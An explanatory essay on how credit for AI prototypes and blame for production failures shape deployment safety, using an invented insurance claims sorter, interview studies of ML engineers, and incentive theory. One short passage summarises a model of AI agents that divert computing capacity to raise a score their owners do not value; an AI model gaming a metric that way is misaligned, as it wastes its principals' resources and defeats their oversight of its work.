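# How credit for AI prototypes and blame for their failures affect the safety of deployment

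## Prototypes, production systems and the people who answer for them

Most AI systems start as a prototype, a version that someone builds to show that an idea can work and tests on inputs they choose. If the idea appeals, the organisation moves the system into production, where real users or processes depend on it. Different people often handle these two stages. Builders create the system and present its results. Maintainers keep it working after launch by reviewing changes, answering alarms and repairing faults.

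Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build and launch but hard and expensive to maintain. They urged teams to reward stability and monitoring as much as gains in accuracy. Their request also raises a concern about deployment safety, which here means how well a system in production avoids harm, including outages, wrong outputs and security failures. If the people who build a system get the credit and leave its problems to those who maintain it, the people with the power to delay a launch have little reason to do so, and safety may suffer. This concern is plausible, but it combines several claims, which an example helps to separate.

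### An insurer's claims sorter

Suppose a home insurer receives 4,000 claims a day. Two data scientists think a model could sort them into claims to pay at once, claims for a human adjuster and claims for the fraud team. They pick the problem, write the code in six weeks and test it on 200 old claims. The model's output matches the original adjusters' decisions on 192 of them. The two demonstrate the prototype to the executives, and the demo goes very well. So far the same two people make the decisions, do the work and get the praise. They also get the call when the model breaks, but at this stage they can restart it without consequences.

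The chief operating officer then decides to launch by the end of the quarter. The work shifts to software engineers, who connect the model to the policy database and the payment system. The company newsletter credits the data scientists and the operating officer, but nobody has asked who will be called if the system fails at night.

To meet the deadline, the engineers copy some of the prototype's code unchanged, including rules that assume the invoice layouts of a few large repair firms. This creates technical debt, the later work that results from taking shortcuts to finish software sooner. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992, and Sculley and colleagues stress that taking on such debt can be sensible if somebody later does the work. They also warn of a significant danger that time pressure will push a prototyping system into use as the production system. At the insurer, the later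 work will fall to people other than the engineers who took the shortcuts.

That is because of the handoff, when the builders transfer the system, and the duty to keep it working, to other people. The data scientists start a new project, and a maintainer in the operations team who had no say in the launch inherits the sorter. To see how it behaves, the maintainer depends on telemetry, data that software collects automatically from a running system, such as how many claims go down each path and how often adjusters overturn the model's choice. Somebody has to build telemetry into the system. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations and found only 11 organisations that collected any. Members of some model teams said their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model tested for accuracy.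 In several organisations, the product team had not planned to test the whole system either.

Seven months in, a large repair firm changes its invoice layout. The model treats the new invoices as suspicious and refers honest customers to the fraud team, leaving them to wait for weeks with holes in their roofs. No alarm sounds because the servers are still running. Eventually a customer goes to a newspaper, and the maintainer is called. The maintainer now does all the work but makes only small decisions, and may need permission even to switch the model off. If the maintainer fixes the problem by evening, others will find little to praise, because they can see only that the sorter works again.

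An engineer will probably fix a failing model with a patch. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers. One had a model that kept missing the name of the Egyptian president because writers spell it in so many ways. Relabelling the training data and retraining was too much work, so the engineer added a simple rule that matched similar spellings. Rules like this pile up, and another engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else depended on them.

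### Why the demo predicted so little

The 200 old claims were closed cases with complete paperwork, because those were the ones the data scientists could get. Teams often have to build models from whatever data is available. Interviewees told Nahar and colleagues about models that did well on the data their teams had received but badly on production data. One participant had to build a model from a spreadsheet of 50 rows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other advantages that research prototypes typically have: well-formed inputs, tools that respond, and a patient observer ready to restart the process.

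A demo can also miss serious mistakes because it is short, without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the sorter makes a seriously damaging mistake on one claim in a thousand. A demo of 200 claims would then show no such mistake about 82 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power of 200). In production, at 4,000 claims a day, the sorter would make about four of them daily.

A presenter can also rerun a demo that fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take several steps to finish a task. They ran 15 language models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Retries can hide such failures. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt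 has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding in all five. A demo with retries measures something close to the first figure, though the second is closer to what matters to a claims department.

Many of the models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, and two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. But most models coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, so the patient observer may matter less than one would guess. These findings rest on only two benchmarks. Still, Rabanser and colleagues' distinction between agents that assist people and agents that act alone applies directly to the insurer. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to an adjuster, but unacceptable if it pays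 and refuses claims by itself.

Another problem is drift, a change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate than when its builders tested it. The new invoice layout is an example, and it had not yet appeared on the day of the demo. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "aging" for the general decline in a model's quality as time passes since its last training. But data can shift without affecting performance. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) reports statistically significant shifts in both inputs and predictions for models monitored on three real data sets, with no linked change in performance. A maintainer who treats every shift as an emergency will therefore do a lot of unnecessary work. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues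 that about 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action, and people who get that many needless alerts learn to ignore the urgent ones too.

Worse, the failures that matter may trigger no alert. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes silent failures, in which a system stays up and returns valid-looking answers while its predictions get worse. Developers can take a while to find out. An engineer in the Shankar interviews never learned how models had done on live data until at least two weeks later. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a real agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals. Its developers get feedback only through financial losses or delays for patients.

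Experienced teams know most of this and act on it. Ten of the 18 engineers in the Shankar study described releasing models to progressively larger groups of users, and engineers typically reviewed the results themselves before each expansion. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74 per cent of respondents relied on people to check outputs. Many real organisations therefore take the precautions that the invented insurer skipped. But both studies covered people who had a working system and agreed to talk about it, so reckless launches are probably rarer among them than among deployments in general.

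### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Who was responsible for the honest customers in the fraud queue? The question has at least four meanings, and the answers can differ.

Everyone whose act or omission contributed to the harm is causally responsible for it. At the insurer, that means the data scientists who tested on tidy claims, the operating officer who set the date, the engineers who copied the code, the repair firm that changed its invoices, and perhaps a maintainer who had muted a noisy alert.

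Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong and deserves censure. People can assign it without an inquiry, and to someone who contributed little to the failure. The maintainer is an easy target because they were the last person to touch the system. Their position is close to what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

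Accountability is narrower. Mark Bovens, writing about public institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, good or bad. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow, because it separates being held to account from volunteering information.

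By this test, a public dashboard of the sorter's error rates provides only transparency, since nobody has to explain the numbers. A meeting at which the maintainer explains the failure to the operating officer, who sets the maintainer's pay, counts as accountability. The data scientists attend no such meeting, and the operating officer faces a forum only if the board decides to ask. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites Olsen's point that accountability also involves establishing facts and assigning causality. This is hard when the people who know the facts have moved on.

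Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. People contribute ideas and rules to an organisation and often leave before it becomes obvious that these did not work, so outsiders face "orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it also depends the most on good records.

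Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, show how little those records can reveal. They study coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with limited human direction. For each event in the work, they ask who had authority, who carried it out, who had to verify it, who bears the consequences and what record survives. They point out that an approval on file shows that a party with authority approved, but not what that party understood. Suppose the company requires a named person's approval, or sign-off, before a release, and the operating officer gave it for the claims sorter. If only a ticked box survives, no later forum can tell whether the officer asked how the builders had chosen those 200 claims.

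Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. Courts can often avoid the many-hands problem because most Western countries accept that an organisation can itself be liable. So the insurer might compensate the customers while the maintainer takes the blame, and we could infer little from either outcome about who caused the failure.

### Four claims that evidence can test

The complaint that builders get the credit and maintainers get the blame contains four separate claims. Each could be true without the next.

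| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Builders earn more credit for launching than for preventing failure | Promotions, pay and prizes favour launches over reliability work of similar difficulty | Maintainers advance as fast as builders, or builders lose rewards when their systems fail |
| Risk passes at the handoff to people who did not choose to launch | The people who answer alarms had no power to refuse or delay the system | Builders stay on call, or maintainers can veto a launch |
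| Blame follows the risk to those people | Investigations, employers or the public fault operators beyond their causal share | Investigations reach the launch decision, and its makers face consequences |
| The result is less safe deployment | Systems whose builders leave fail more often or more badly than comparable systems whose builders stay | Comparable systems do equally well, or specialist maintainers make them safer |

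The economic theory of incentives gives a reason to expect the pattern in the first claim, because people tend to put effort into whatever their employer can measure and reward. But the theory doesn't show that the pattern exists. Promotion records and pay rules would be far better evidence than engineers' complaints, which are easy to collect and may come mostly from people who feel badly treated.

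The second claim looks weaker than the insurance story suggests. In 18 of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the team that developed the model also deployed it, and in five more a single team handled both model and product. Only four passed the model to a separate product team to deploy and run, and the remaining one was a startup with its own deployment team. But a model can also change hands without a formal transfer between teams, because people change jobs while the model stays in use. Many of the engineers in the Shankar interviews had not built the first version of the model they looked after, and one said that some models at their company had been around for six or seven years.

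Testing the third claim requires comparing the blame a person receives for a failure with their part in causing it, so someone must first work out the causes. A count of blamed maintainers would prove little, because some of them will have made real mistakes.

The fourth claim matters most for safety and is the hardest to test. A single disaster cannot settle it, because nobody knows how the same system would have fared if its builders had still been on call. Comparing many systems helps only if they are alike, and a company may be more inclined to hand over the difficult ones. Measurements are also scarce. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production. The first three claims could also be true and the fourth false. An insurer might praise its data scientists, leave the night calls to operations,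 and still launch safely if someone with the authority to stop the launch had to watch the sorter handle a month of real insurance claims before it affected any payments.

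## Why visible work crowds out prevention

With a spare week before the demo, the insurer's two data scientists could have improved the screens the executives were about to see or checked how the sorter handled invoice layouts that were new to it. The executives would have noticed better screens, but they would probably never have heard about the invoice check, even if it had prevented all the later trouble. Economists and management researchers have studied choices like this for decades, mostly outside software, and their work helps explain why capable and honest people neglect prevention.

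### A measured task and an unmeasured one

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom discussed whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills the tests covered and stop encouraging curiosity and teaching good writing. Both could be right, because pay affects how people divide their effort as well as how much effort they make.

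The simplest version of the model has a worker with two tasks, who puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other. The employer can measure the result of task 1, with some random error, but cannot measure task 2 at all. The worker gets a salary β plus a rate α for each unit of measured output x:

pay = β + αx, where x = t₁ + random error

Effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂) in time and fatigue. The worker adds effort to task 1 until one more unit costs as much as it earns. Task 2 earns nothing, so the worker does it only until it stops being worth doing for its own sake. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the cost of one more unit of effort on each task, this gives

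C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

What matters next is C₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. It is positive when the tasks compete, as they do for an engineer who has already spent fifty hours on a demo and now has to find time for testing. From the two conditions above, a higher rate of pay for task 1 changes effort on task 2 by

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

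C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets more tiring. The model's assumptions about how tiring work is make the denominator positive, so if the tasks compete, a stronger reward for the measured task reduces work on the unmeasured one. In the extreme case, an hour is equally tiring on either task, and any positive α leads the worker to spend every hour on task 1.

A sensible employer would take this into account. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the firm of one more unit of effort on each task, r the worker's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the measurement error. The best rate is

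α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The bottom of this fraction reflects the familiar argument that large bonuses based on noisy measures make people's pay depend on luck. The top accounts for the second task by subtracting the value of the unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. If that value is large enough, the best rate is zero or even negative. Holmström and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and only total effort matters to the worker. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

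In this model, an employer who understood the problem could therefore avoid neglecting prevention by paying builders a flat salary and asking them to test thoroughly. Holmström (2018) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that most employees do get fixed pay. But people on flat salaries still want promotions and good references. Holmström argues that these career incentives distort effort in much the same way as bonuses, because bosses can see some signs of performance more easily than others. A demo to executives is among the most visible work an engineer does.

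Holmström's lecture includes two cases from outside software. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily, and as the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, which Holmström considers a likely contributor to the spill, among many others. The BP case is closer to software because the neglected work was mostly mundane. A slight delay in repairing a backup system looks harmless to people under pressure to find oil.

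Holmström and Milgrom's theory gives employers a reason to use handoffs. It shows that if an employer can divide tasks freely between two people, one should get the tasks that are easy to measure and the other should get the rest. The employer can then reward measured work strongly without drawing anyone away from unmeasured work. A company that rewards builders for launches and pays maintainers a steady salary is roughly following this advice.

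But the advice works only if the tasks are separable, and Holmström and Milgrom point out that a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed. Builders can make the same trade. By the time the insurer's maintainer inherited the sorter, the data scientists had decided which claims to test it on. Holmström adds that when the results of someone's work appear only after a successor has taken over, it may be more efficient to keep the original person in the job.

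### A constructed example: ten weeks before a launch

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has ten weeks before a launch. Each week spent polishing the demo is worth $20,000 to the firm. Each week spent on hardening, which means making the system less likely to fail in production, prevents $60,000 in later losses.

The builders get full credit for polish because everyone sees it. They get credit for an averted loss only if somebody notices it, which has probability q, and if they are still there when that happens. If m is the probability that they have moved on, and the two chances are independent, a week of hardening earns them expected credit of

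$60,000 × q × (1 − m)

With q = 0.2 and m = 0.5, that comes to $6,000, so builders who care about credit will spend all ten weeks on polish. The firm gets $200,000 of value instead of the $600,000 it could have had, a loss of $400,000. These builders would choose hardening only if q(1 − m) exceeded 1/3.

| Chance that someone notices (q) | Chance that the builders have moved on (m) | Credit for a week of hardening | What the builders do |
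|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $6,000 | Polish |
| 0.2 | 0 | $12,000 | Polish |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $15,000 | Polish |
| 0.5 | 0 | $30,000 | Harden |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | $24,000 | Harden |

Keeping the builders in place (m = 0) doubles their credit for hardening, but they still choose polish as long as q stays at 0.2. There are good reasons for q to be low. An averted loss of $60,000 might be a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $6 million. In 99 cases out of 100, nothing would have gone wrong even without the hardening, and in the other case the hardening prevents the loss, so no one sees it.

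The all-or-nothing result holds only if every week of hardening is worth the same. In practice, a team would fix the most dangerous faults first. With q = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the builders' credit is a tenth of the loss they avert, so they would keep hardening while each week averted more than $200,000. The firm would want them to continue until a week averted only $20,000. This outcome is more realistic than one in which the team does no testing, and it suggests that teams typically fail by stopping too early.

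The arithmetic would stay the same if the firm instead punished the losses that happen, which are much easier to see. Here q would be the probability that the firm correctly traces a loss back to the builders, and the firm still couldn't punish anyone who has left. With m = 0.5, q would have to be above two thirds.

### The capability trap

The example covers a single launch. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe what happens when an organisation keeps making the same choice. Over a decade, they conducted more than a dozen in-depth case studies in industries including car making, chemicals, semiconductors and telecommunications.

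An organisation's output can be modelled as the hours people work multiplied by the organisation's capability, roughly how much an hour of work produces. Capability declines without upkeep, because machines wear out and procedures go out of date. A manager who needs more output can ask people to work longer, which helps immediately but only for as long as they keep it up. The manager can also have them improve the process, which has a more lasting effect but can take months for a simple machine and years for something like product development.

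Once people cannot work any more hours, they make time by skipping maintenance, training and documentation, which Repenning and Sterman call the shortcuts loop. Shortcuts are tempting because capability does not fall straight away, so for a while the organisation gets more output while doing less upkeep. An engineer who skips documentation to finish on time has to deal with the consequences only when she comes back to fix bugs, or leaves them to someone else if she has handed off the work.

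Cutting upkeep can raise output at first and lower it later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team works 40 hours a week, with 30 on output and 10 on upkeep. If it drops the upkeep and spends all 40 hours on output, output immediately rises by a third. If capability then falls by 5 per cent a month, output stays above its old level for five months, but after a year it is 28 per cent below that level. By then the team is behind on its targets and has even less time for upkeep, so capability continues to fall, a cycle known as the capability trap. The same feedback can also help an organisation, because a team that fixes the causes of its problems has more time to fix others.

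Repenning and Sterman think that managers often draw the wrong lesson from experience. People tend to look for causes close to the effect, so they are more likely to blame the operator standing next to a faulty part than a cut to the maintenance programme last year. In their illustration, a manager wants six more hours of productive work per person per week and puts pressure on the staff. People gain two hours by taking fewer breaks and spending less time on the web, and the other four by quietly cutting training and improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking, which overestimates the effect of harder work by a factor of three. When capability later falls, the pressure is long past, and the manager blames the staff again. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error. The figures are hypothetical, so they show how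 the mistake could arise but not how large it usually is.

In all the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely kept quiet about serious design problems because they feared retribution. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them exaggerated progress and hid known defects, hoping that somebody else's would come out first and leave time to catch up. Repenning and Sterman report in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002) that managers at a carmaker also misled engineers, often telling them they had less time than they really did.

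Organisations that depend on last-minute rescues also promote the people who are good at them. Those people then tend to favour others like themselves, until much of senior management consists of what Repenning and Sterman call "war heroes". One project leader said that delivering under duress was how they had risen.

If Repenning and Sterman are right, credit depends more on whether people can see the work than on who does it, so the complaint that builders get the credit and maintainers get the blame is too simple. A maintainer who spends all night restoring a crashed system while the vice-presidents watch may get promoted for it, while a builder who spends a quiet week testing a system on unusual invoices gets no such reward. The person rewarded least may be the maintainer whose system never crashes, because nobody sees the work that prevents the crashes.

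### How well the theory has held up

The 2002 study compares two improvement programmes at that carmaker, both under the same executive, using 64 interviews and company records. One programme cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other introduced a new process for developing products, and it failed. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, while engineers said they had never had time to take the courses. One engineer said that people were severely punished only for missing a product launch.

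Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. The factory saw results within months, but a development project took over three years. They conclude that the trap is most likely when improvements take a long time to pay off, when many other things change in the meantime and when people have no slack. Two programmes at one company cannot establish this, and Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that people may remember failures differently once they know the outcome.

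Their 2001 article describes a larger comparison at the chemicals company Du Pont, which was spending more on maintenance than the leading firms in its industry, yet its plants ran less of the time. Du Pont introduced a programme of planned maintenance. In plants that adopted it by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent, while they rose by 7 per cent in 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants that joined early may already have had better managers, which could explain some of the gap. A smaller example, from a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, is harder to attribute to other causes. Workers there had known for eight years how to stop wasting butane. When they finally did it, the job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

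Experiments disagree on whether paying for quantity lowers quality. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories extra pay for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. Workers produced more at lower quality, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with flat-rate base pay. Workers on piece rates had presumably been favouring quantity already. An earlier draft of the paper lists several studies that support the multitask model, but also three field experiments in which pay for quantity did not affect quality. Salaried engineers who can win a promotion with a launch seem more like the flat-rate workers, although sewing or assembling goods is very different from building software.

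Some evidence comes from *Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016), a study of two software development organisations that worked in similar settings but ended up with very different capabilities. Rahmandad and Repenning argue that managers systematically overloaded their staff by adjusting the workload a little at a time in search of the best balance. *Dynamics of Platform-Based Product Development* (Rahmandad, 2005) had already given a similar account, based on fieldwork at a large firm, in which the extra work created by an overload shows up late. Neither paper concerns machine learning, but the organisations they describe are much more like an AI team than a chemical plant is.

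### What can protect prevention

Builders may care about things that the ten-week example leaves out, such as professional pride. With q = 0.2 and m = 0.5, hardening earns $14,000 a week less credit than polish, so pride could lead builders to choose hardening if it were worth more than that to them, as it may well be for many engineers. Someone who would be ashamed to release a fragile system has a reason to test it even if nobody notices. But pride can also lead people to spend their time on a cleverer model.

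A reputation for careful work would also help, particularly if it followed people to their next employer, but reputations form slowly when serious failures are rare. A builder whose systems each have a 10 per cent chance of failing badly has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five launches without a bad failure. Repeated dealings can partly make up for this, because colleagues who review each other's code for years learn who cuts corners long before anything breaks. If those colleagues have a say in promotions, q could be much higher than 0.2.

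A firm has a reason to prevent failures if its customers can leave, but it still has to give its staff a reason to prevent them too. Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks it lost far more from the damage to its reputation. The risk of such losses did not stop the branch managers, whose bonuses depended on new accounts. Customers also have to notice a failure before they can leave because of it, and some of the people a system harms are not customers.

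Losses that fall on everyone are a further problem. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to raising a score that the owners do not value. Market prices partly restrain the agents, because an extra unit of useful work is worth more when such work is scarce. But the restraint weakens if diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, since that loss hurts the return on useful work more than it hurts the score. Pinter's agents are software, so the model is only an analogy for employees, but a builder's credit for a successful demo is, like the score, fairly safe from whatever happens later.

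### Which assumptions fit AI work

An AI team can get a benchmark score in an afternoon, but evidence that a system is safe in production may take months to collect. Most of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied collected no telemetry, which implies a low q. Errors are also hard to notice, because a wrong prediction looks just like a right one, whereas defective car parts pile up on the factory floor. When errors do rise, the cause may be drift or a new model version, so it is hard to connect them with testing that somebody skipped a year earlier.

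Other assumptions fit less well. Feedback on an AI system can be much faster than in car design, since even a two-week wait for live results is short compared with the three years that a new car part took. If a product-recommendation model's mistakes quickly reduce sales, its builders can measure the benefit of prevention and have good reason to do it. The theory therefore predicts the worst neglect where harm is rare or slow to appear, or where it falls on people whose complaints never reach the team.

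The tasks sometimes support each other. Automated tests make a system safer, and they also let builders change it faster, because builders can see at once what they have broken. In the model, C₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding visible progress increases testing. Nahar and colleagues found that the team that develops a model often deploys it too, so builders do not always leave. This should reduce m, though the example shows that staying is not enough if nobody notices prevention.

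Checking an AI system's output is also preventive work, and it becomes harder to reward as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers checkers who can save effort by accepting whatever the AI produces. It builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that under certain payment schemes the cost of keeping checkers attentive can grow rapidly as the AI gets more accurate. For example, if a firm pays a checker a bonus for each correct final answer, careful checking earns extra money only when the AI was wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the same care earns a tenth as much, so the firm would need a bonus ten times as large to keep the checker equally careful. A claims adjuster paid this way has less reason to look closely at the output of a nearly perfect sorter than at that of a mediocre one, even if the few remaining mistakes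 seriously harm claimants.

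## What AI organisations reward

Organisations may neglect the work of preventing errors in training data because collecting, labelling and checking data takes a long time, few people outside the team see it, and a mistake can go unnoticed until well after launch. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI for fields where errors can seriously hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis, landslide detection and lending. Twenty-three worked mainly in or on India, 16 in or on the United States and 14 in or on East and West African countries.

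Ninety-two per cent of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a problem with data that causes further problems and leaves technical debt behind, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in the same project. The researchers sorted the cascades into four types.

| What set off the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messy physical conditions | 54.7% | A roadside camera moved slightly, and the model stopped detecting traffic violations |
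| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model sent patrollers to the wrong places because its data left out most poaching attacks |
| Conflicting reward systems | 32.1% | Data collectors left a GPS app recording once an hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its format |

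Cascades of the first type took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared in production. By then the people who chose the training data may have changed jobs. In the ten-week example, the chance that the builders have moved on, m, would be high.

Interviewees also described a low q, the chance that anyone notices. They said improvements to data were hard to track and rarely rewarded, whereas a new model could lead to a publication, citations and a better job. Some clients expected "magic" from AI and gave little attention to how a team had achieved a high score. In response, some practitioners tuned their models to perform well in client demonstrations.

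The 32.1 per cent figure for "conflicting reward systems" counts interviewees whose projects suffered because AI practitioners wanted one thing and the people collecting their data, such as nurses, patrollers and farmers, had reason to do another. A community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality, and eventually lost interest in collecting it well. Some field workers made data up. Only two of the 16 interviewees in the American group reported this type of cascade, compared with eight of the 14 in the African group. The figure does not measure how AI companies promote their engineers. The finding about models and prestige comes from what interviewees said, and the researchers did not quantify it.

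The study also cannot show that poor rewards caused the cascades, because it did not compare teams that rewarded data work with teams that did not. Many interviewees had learned on clean practice datasets and were unprepared for real ones, and 74 per cent had to collect data from scratch. Most understood that data quality mattered and cared about the people their systems would affect.

Seventeen of the 53 interviewees were startup founders, who cannot easily hand over a system and move to another team. Since only four interviewees had avoided data cascades, at least 13 of the founders had experienced one. Keeping builders close to their systems evidently doesn't prevent cascades if the builders can't foresee them. Some teams did prevent them. Two people working on aquaculture planned their data collection in advance and took such detailed field notes that a record of a lunch break later saved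 a large part of their dataset. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) proposed that organisations reward employees for work like this, including the maintenance of existing datasets.

### Staff who can object but cannot stop a launch

Large technology companies also employ people specifically to prevent harm. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of them with experience of AI ethics work, mostly inside technology companies. Like maintainers, ethics staff have to deal with the risks of systems that other people decide to launch.

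The ethics teams' colleagues were mostly friendly, but time pressure was a problem. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and product managers, who run a product's schedule and budget, resisted advice that would delay it. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changing it would be expensive. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Academics had repeatedly criticised one company for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there who worked outside ethics had never seen a need to consult its fairness team, because product teams had their own standards and reviewed their own launches.

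Company metrics made the ethics staff's case harder to prove. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to assess whether slowing down its AI products would reduce harm. To persuade anyone, the intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by slowing them down, and the intern never saw such concrete evidence. The people who wanted more engagement did not have to prove that it was harmless. A fairness metric might have helped, and several interviewees were trying to write one. But when one of them recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85, and there was often no good answer.

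Frequent reorganisations did further damage. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on people they knew, and they could suddenly lose those contacts in a reorganisation. Reorganising presumably also makes it harder to trace a failure to whoever made the decision, which is Bovens's problem of orphaned decisions.

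Several interviewees thought that objecting could endanger their careers. One said that being "very loud" about slowing down was risky because the process had no place for it. Another started a company's ethics work, then left when he realised that he would be the one to see any serious problem around a launch and might have to blow the whistle without protection. Many participants believed that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. Ali and colleagues did not measure how often objectors lost a promotion or a job, so the study is better evidence of fear than of retaliation. That fear could still affect safety if it keeps people quiet in the last weeks before a launch.

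It's hard to tell how typical these accounts are. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. As a small check, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

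Later research mostly agrees with Ali and colleagues. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry who work on "responsible AI", a broad label for fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and burnout, and many met resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners from various industries also described workplaces that put speed and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection.

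The 120 studies are not independent measurements of how companies treat safety. Most of the research in the review consists of interviews, with 27 participants on average, and many participants do responsible-AI work themselves. Like people in almost any job, they are likely to say that their work needs more staff. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

### Signs that prevention can earn credit

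The same review contains good evidence that companies have changed. In studies from before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a volunteer or followed a public scandal. In later studies, many practitioners had established procedures for it, and some companies had created specialist jobs. Teams increasingly kept databases of user-reported failures. A few studies found that good documentation had become a performance indicator for some practitioners, and that this kept them at a tedious task. Their employers had made preventive work visible and then rewarded it, which is roughly what the theory recommends. But the theory also predicts that people will focus on whatever the indicator measures, and practitioners in several studies worried that their documentation was turning into box-ticking.

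A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, then get a committee's approval for any sensitive use. This arrangement is stronger because the committee can say no before the team has spent months on the product. Other ethics staff got results by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. This can work well for a fault that users would notice, but probably less well for one that mainly harms people who never use the product.

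Maintenance can also be a career. Many large technology firms pay site reliability engineers mainly to keep services running, although this does not show whether these engineers are promoted as quickly as colleagues who launch products.

### What promotion depends on

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles in several countries about generative AI. One interviewee, whom they call Jae, wanted a promotion but could not ship a product, and said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae was frightened by how much untracked AI people were shipping, but also thought it would be a disaster for the company to block launches without telling people how to proceed. A product manager in that position has a strong reason to want a quick, clear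 safety review and to avoid a vague one.

In the survey, 37 per cent said that a lack of incentives made it harder for them or their team to use generative AI responsibly. More said that they lacked resources or tools (46 per cent) or that it was unclear what responsible use meant (77 per cent), and better promotion rules would not help a manager who doesn't know what to test.

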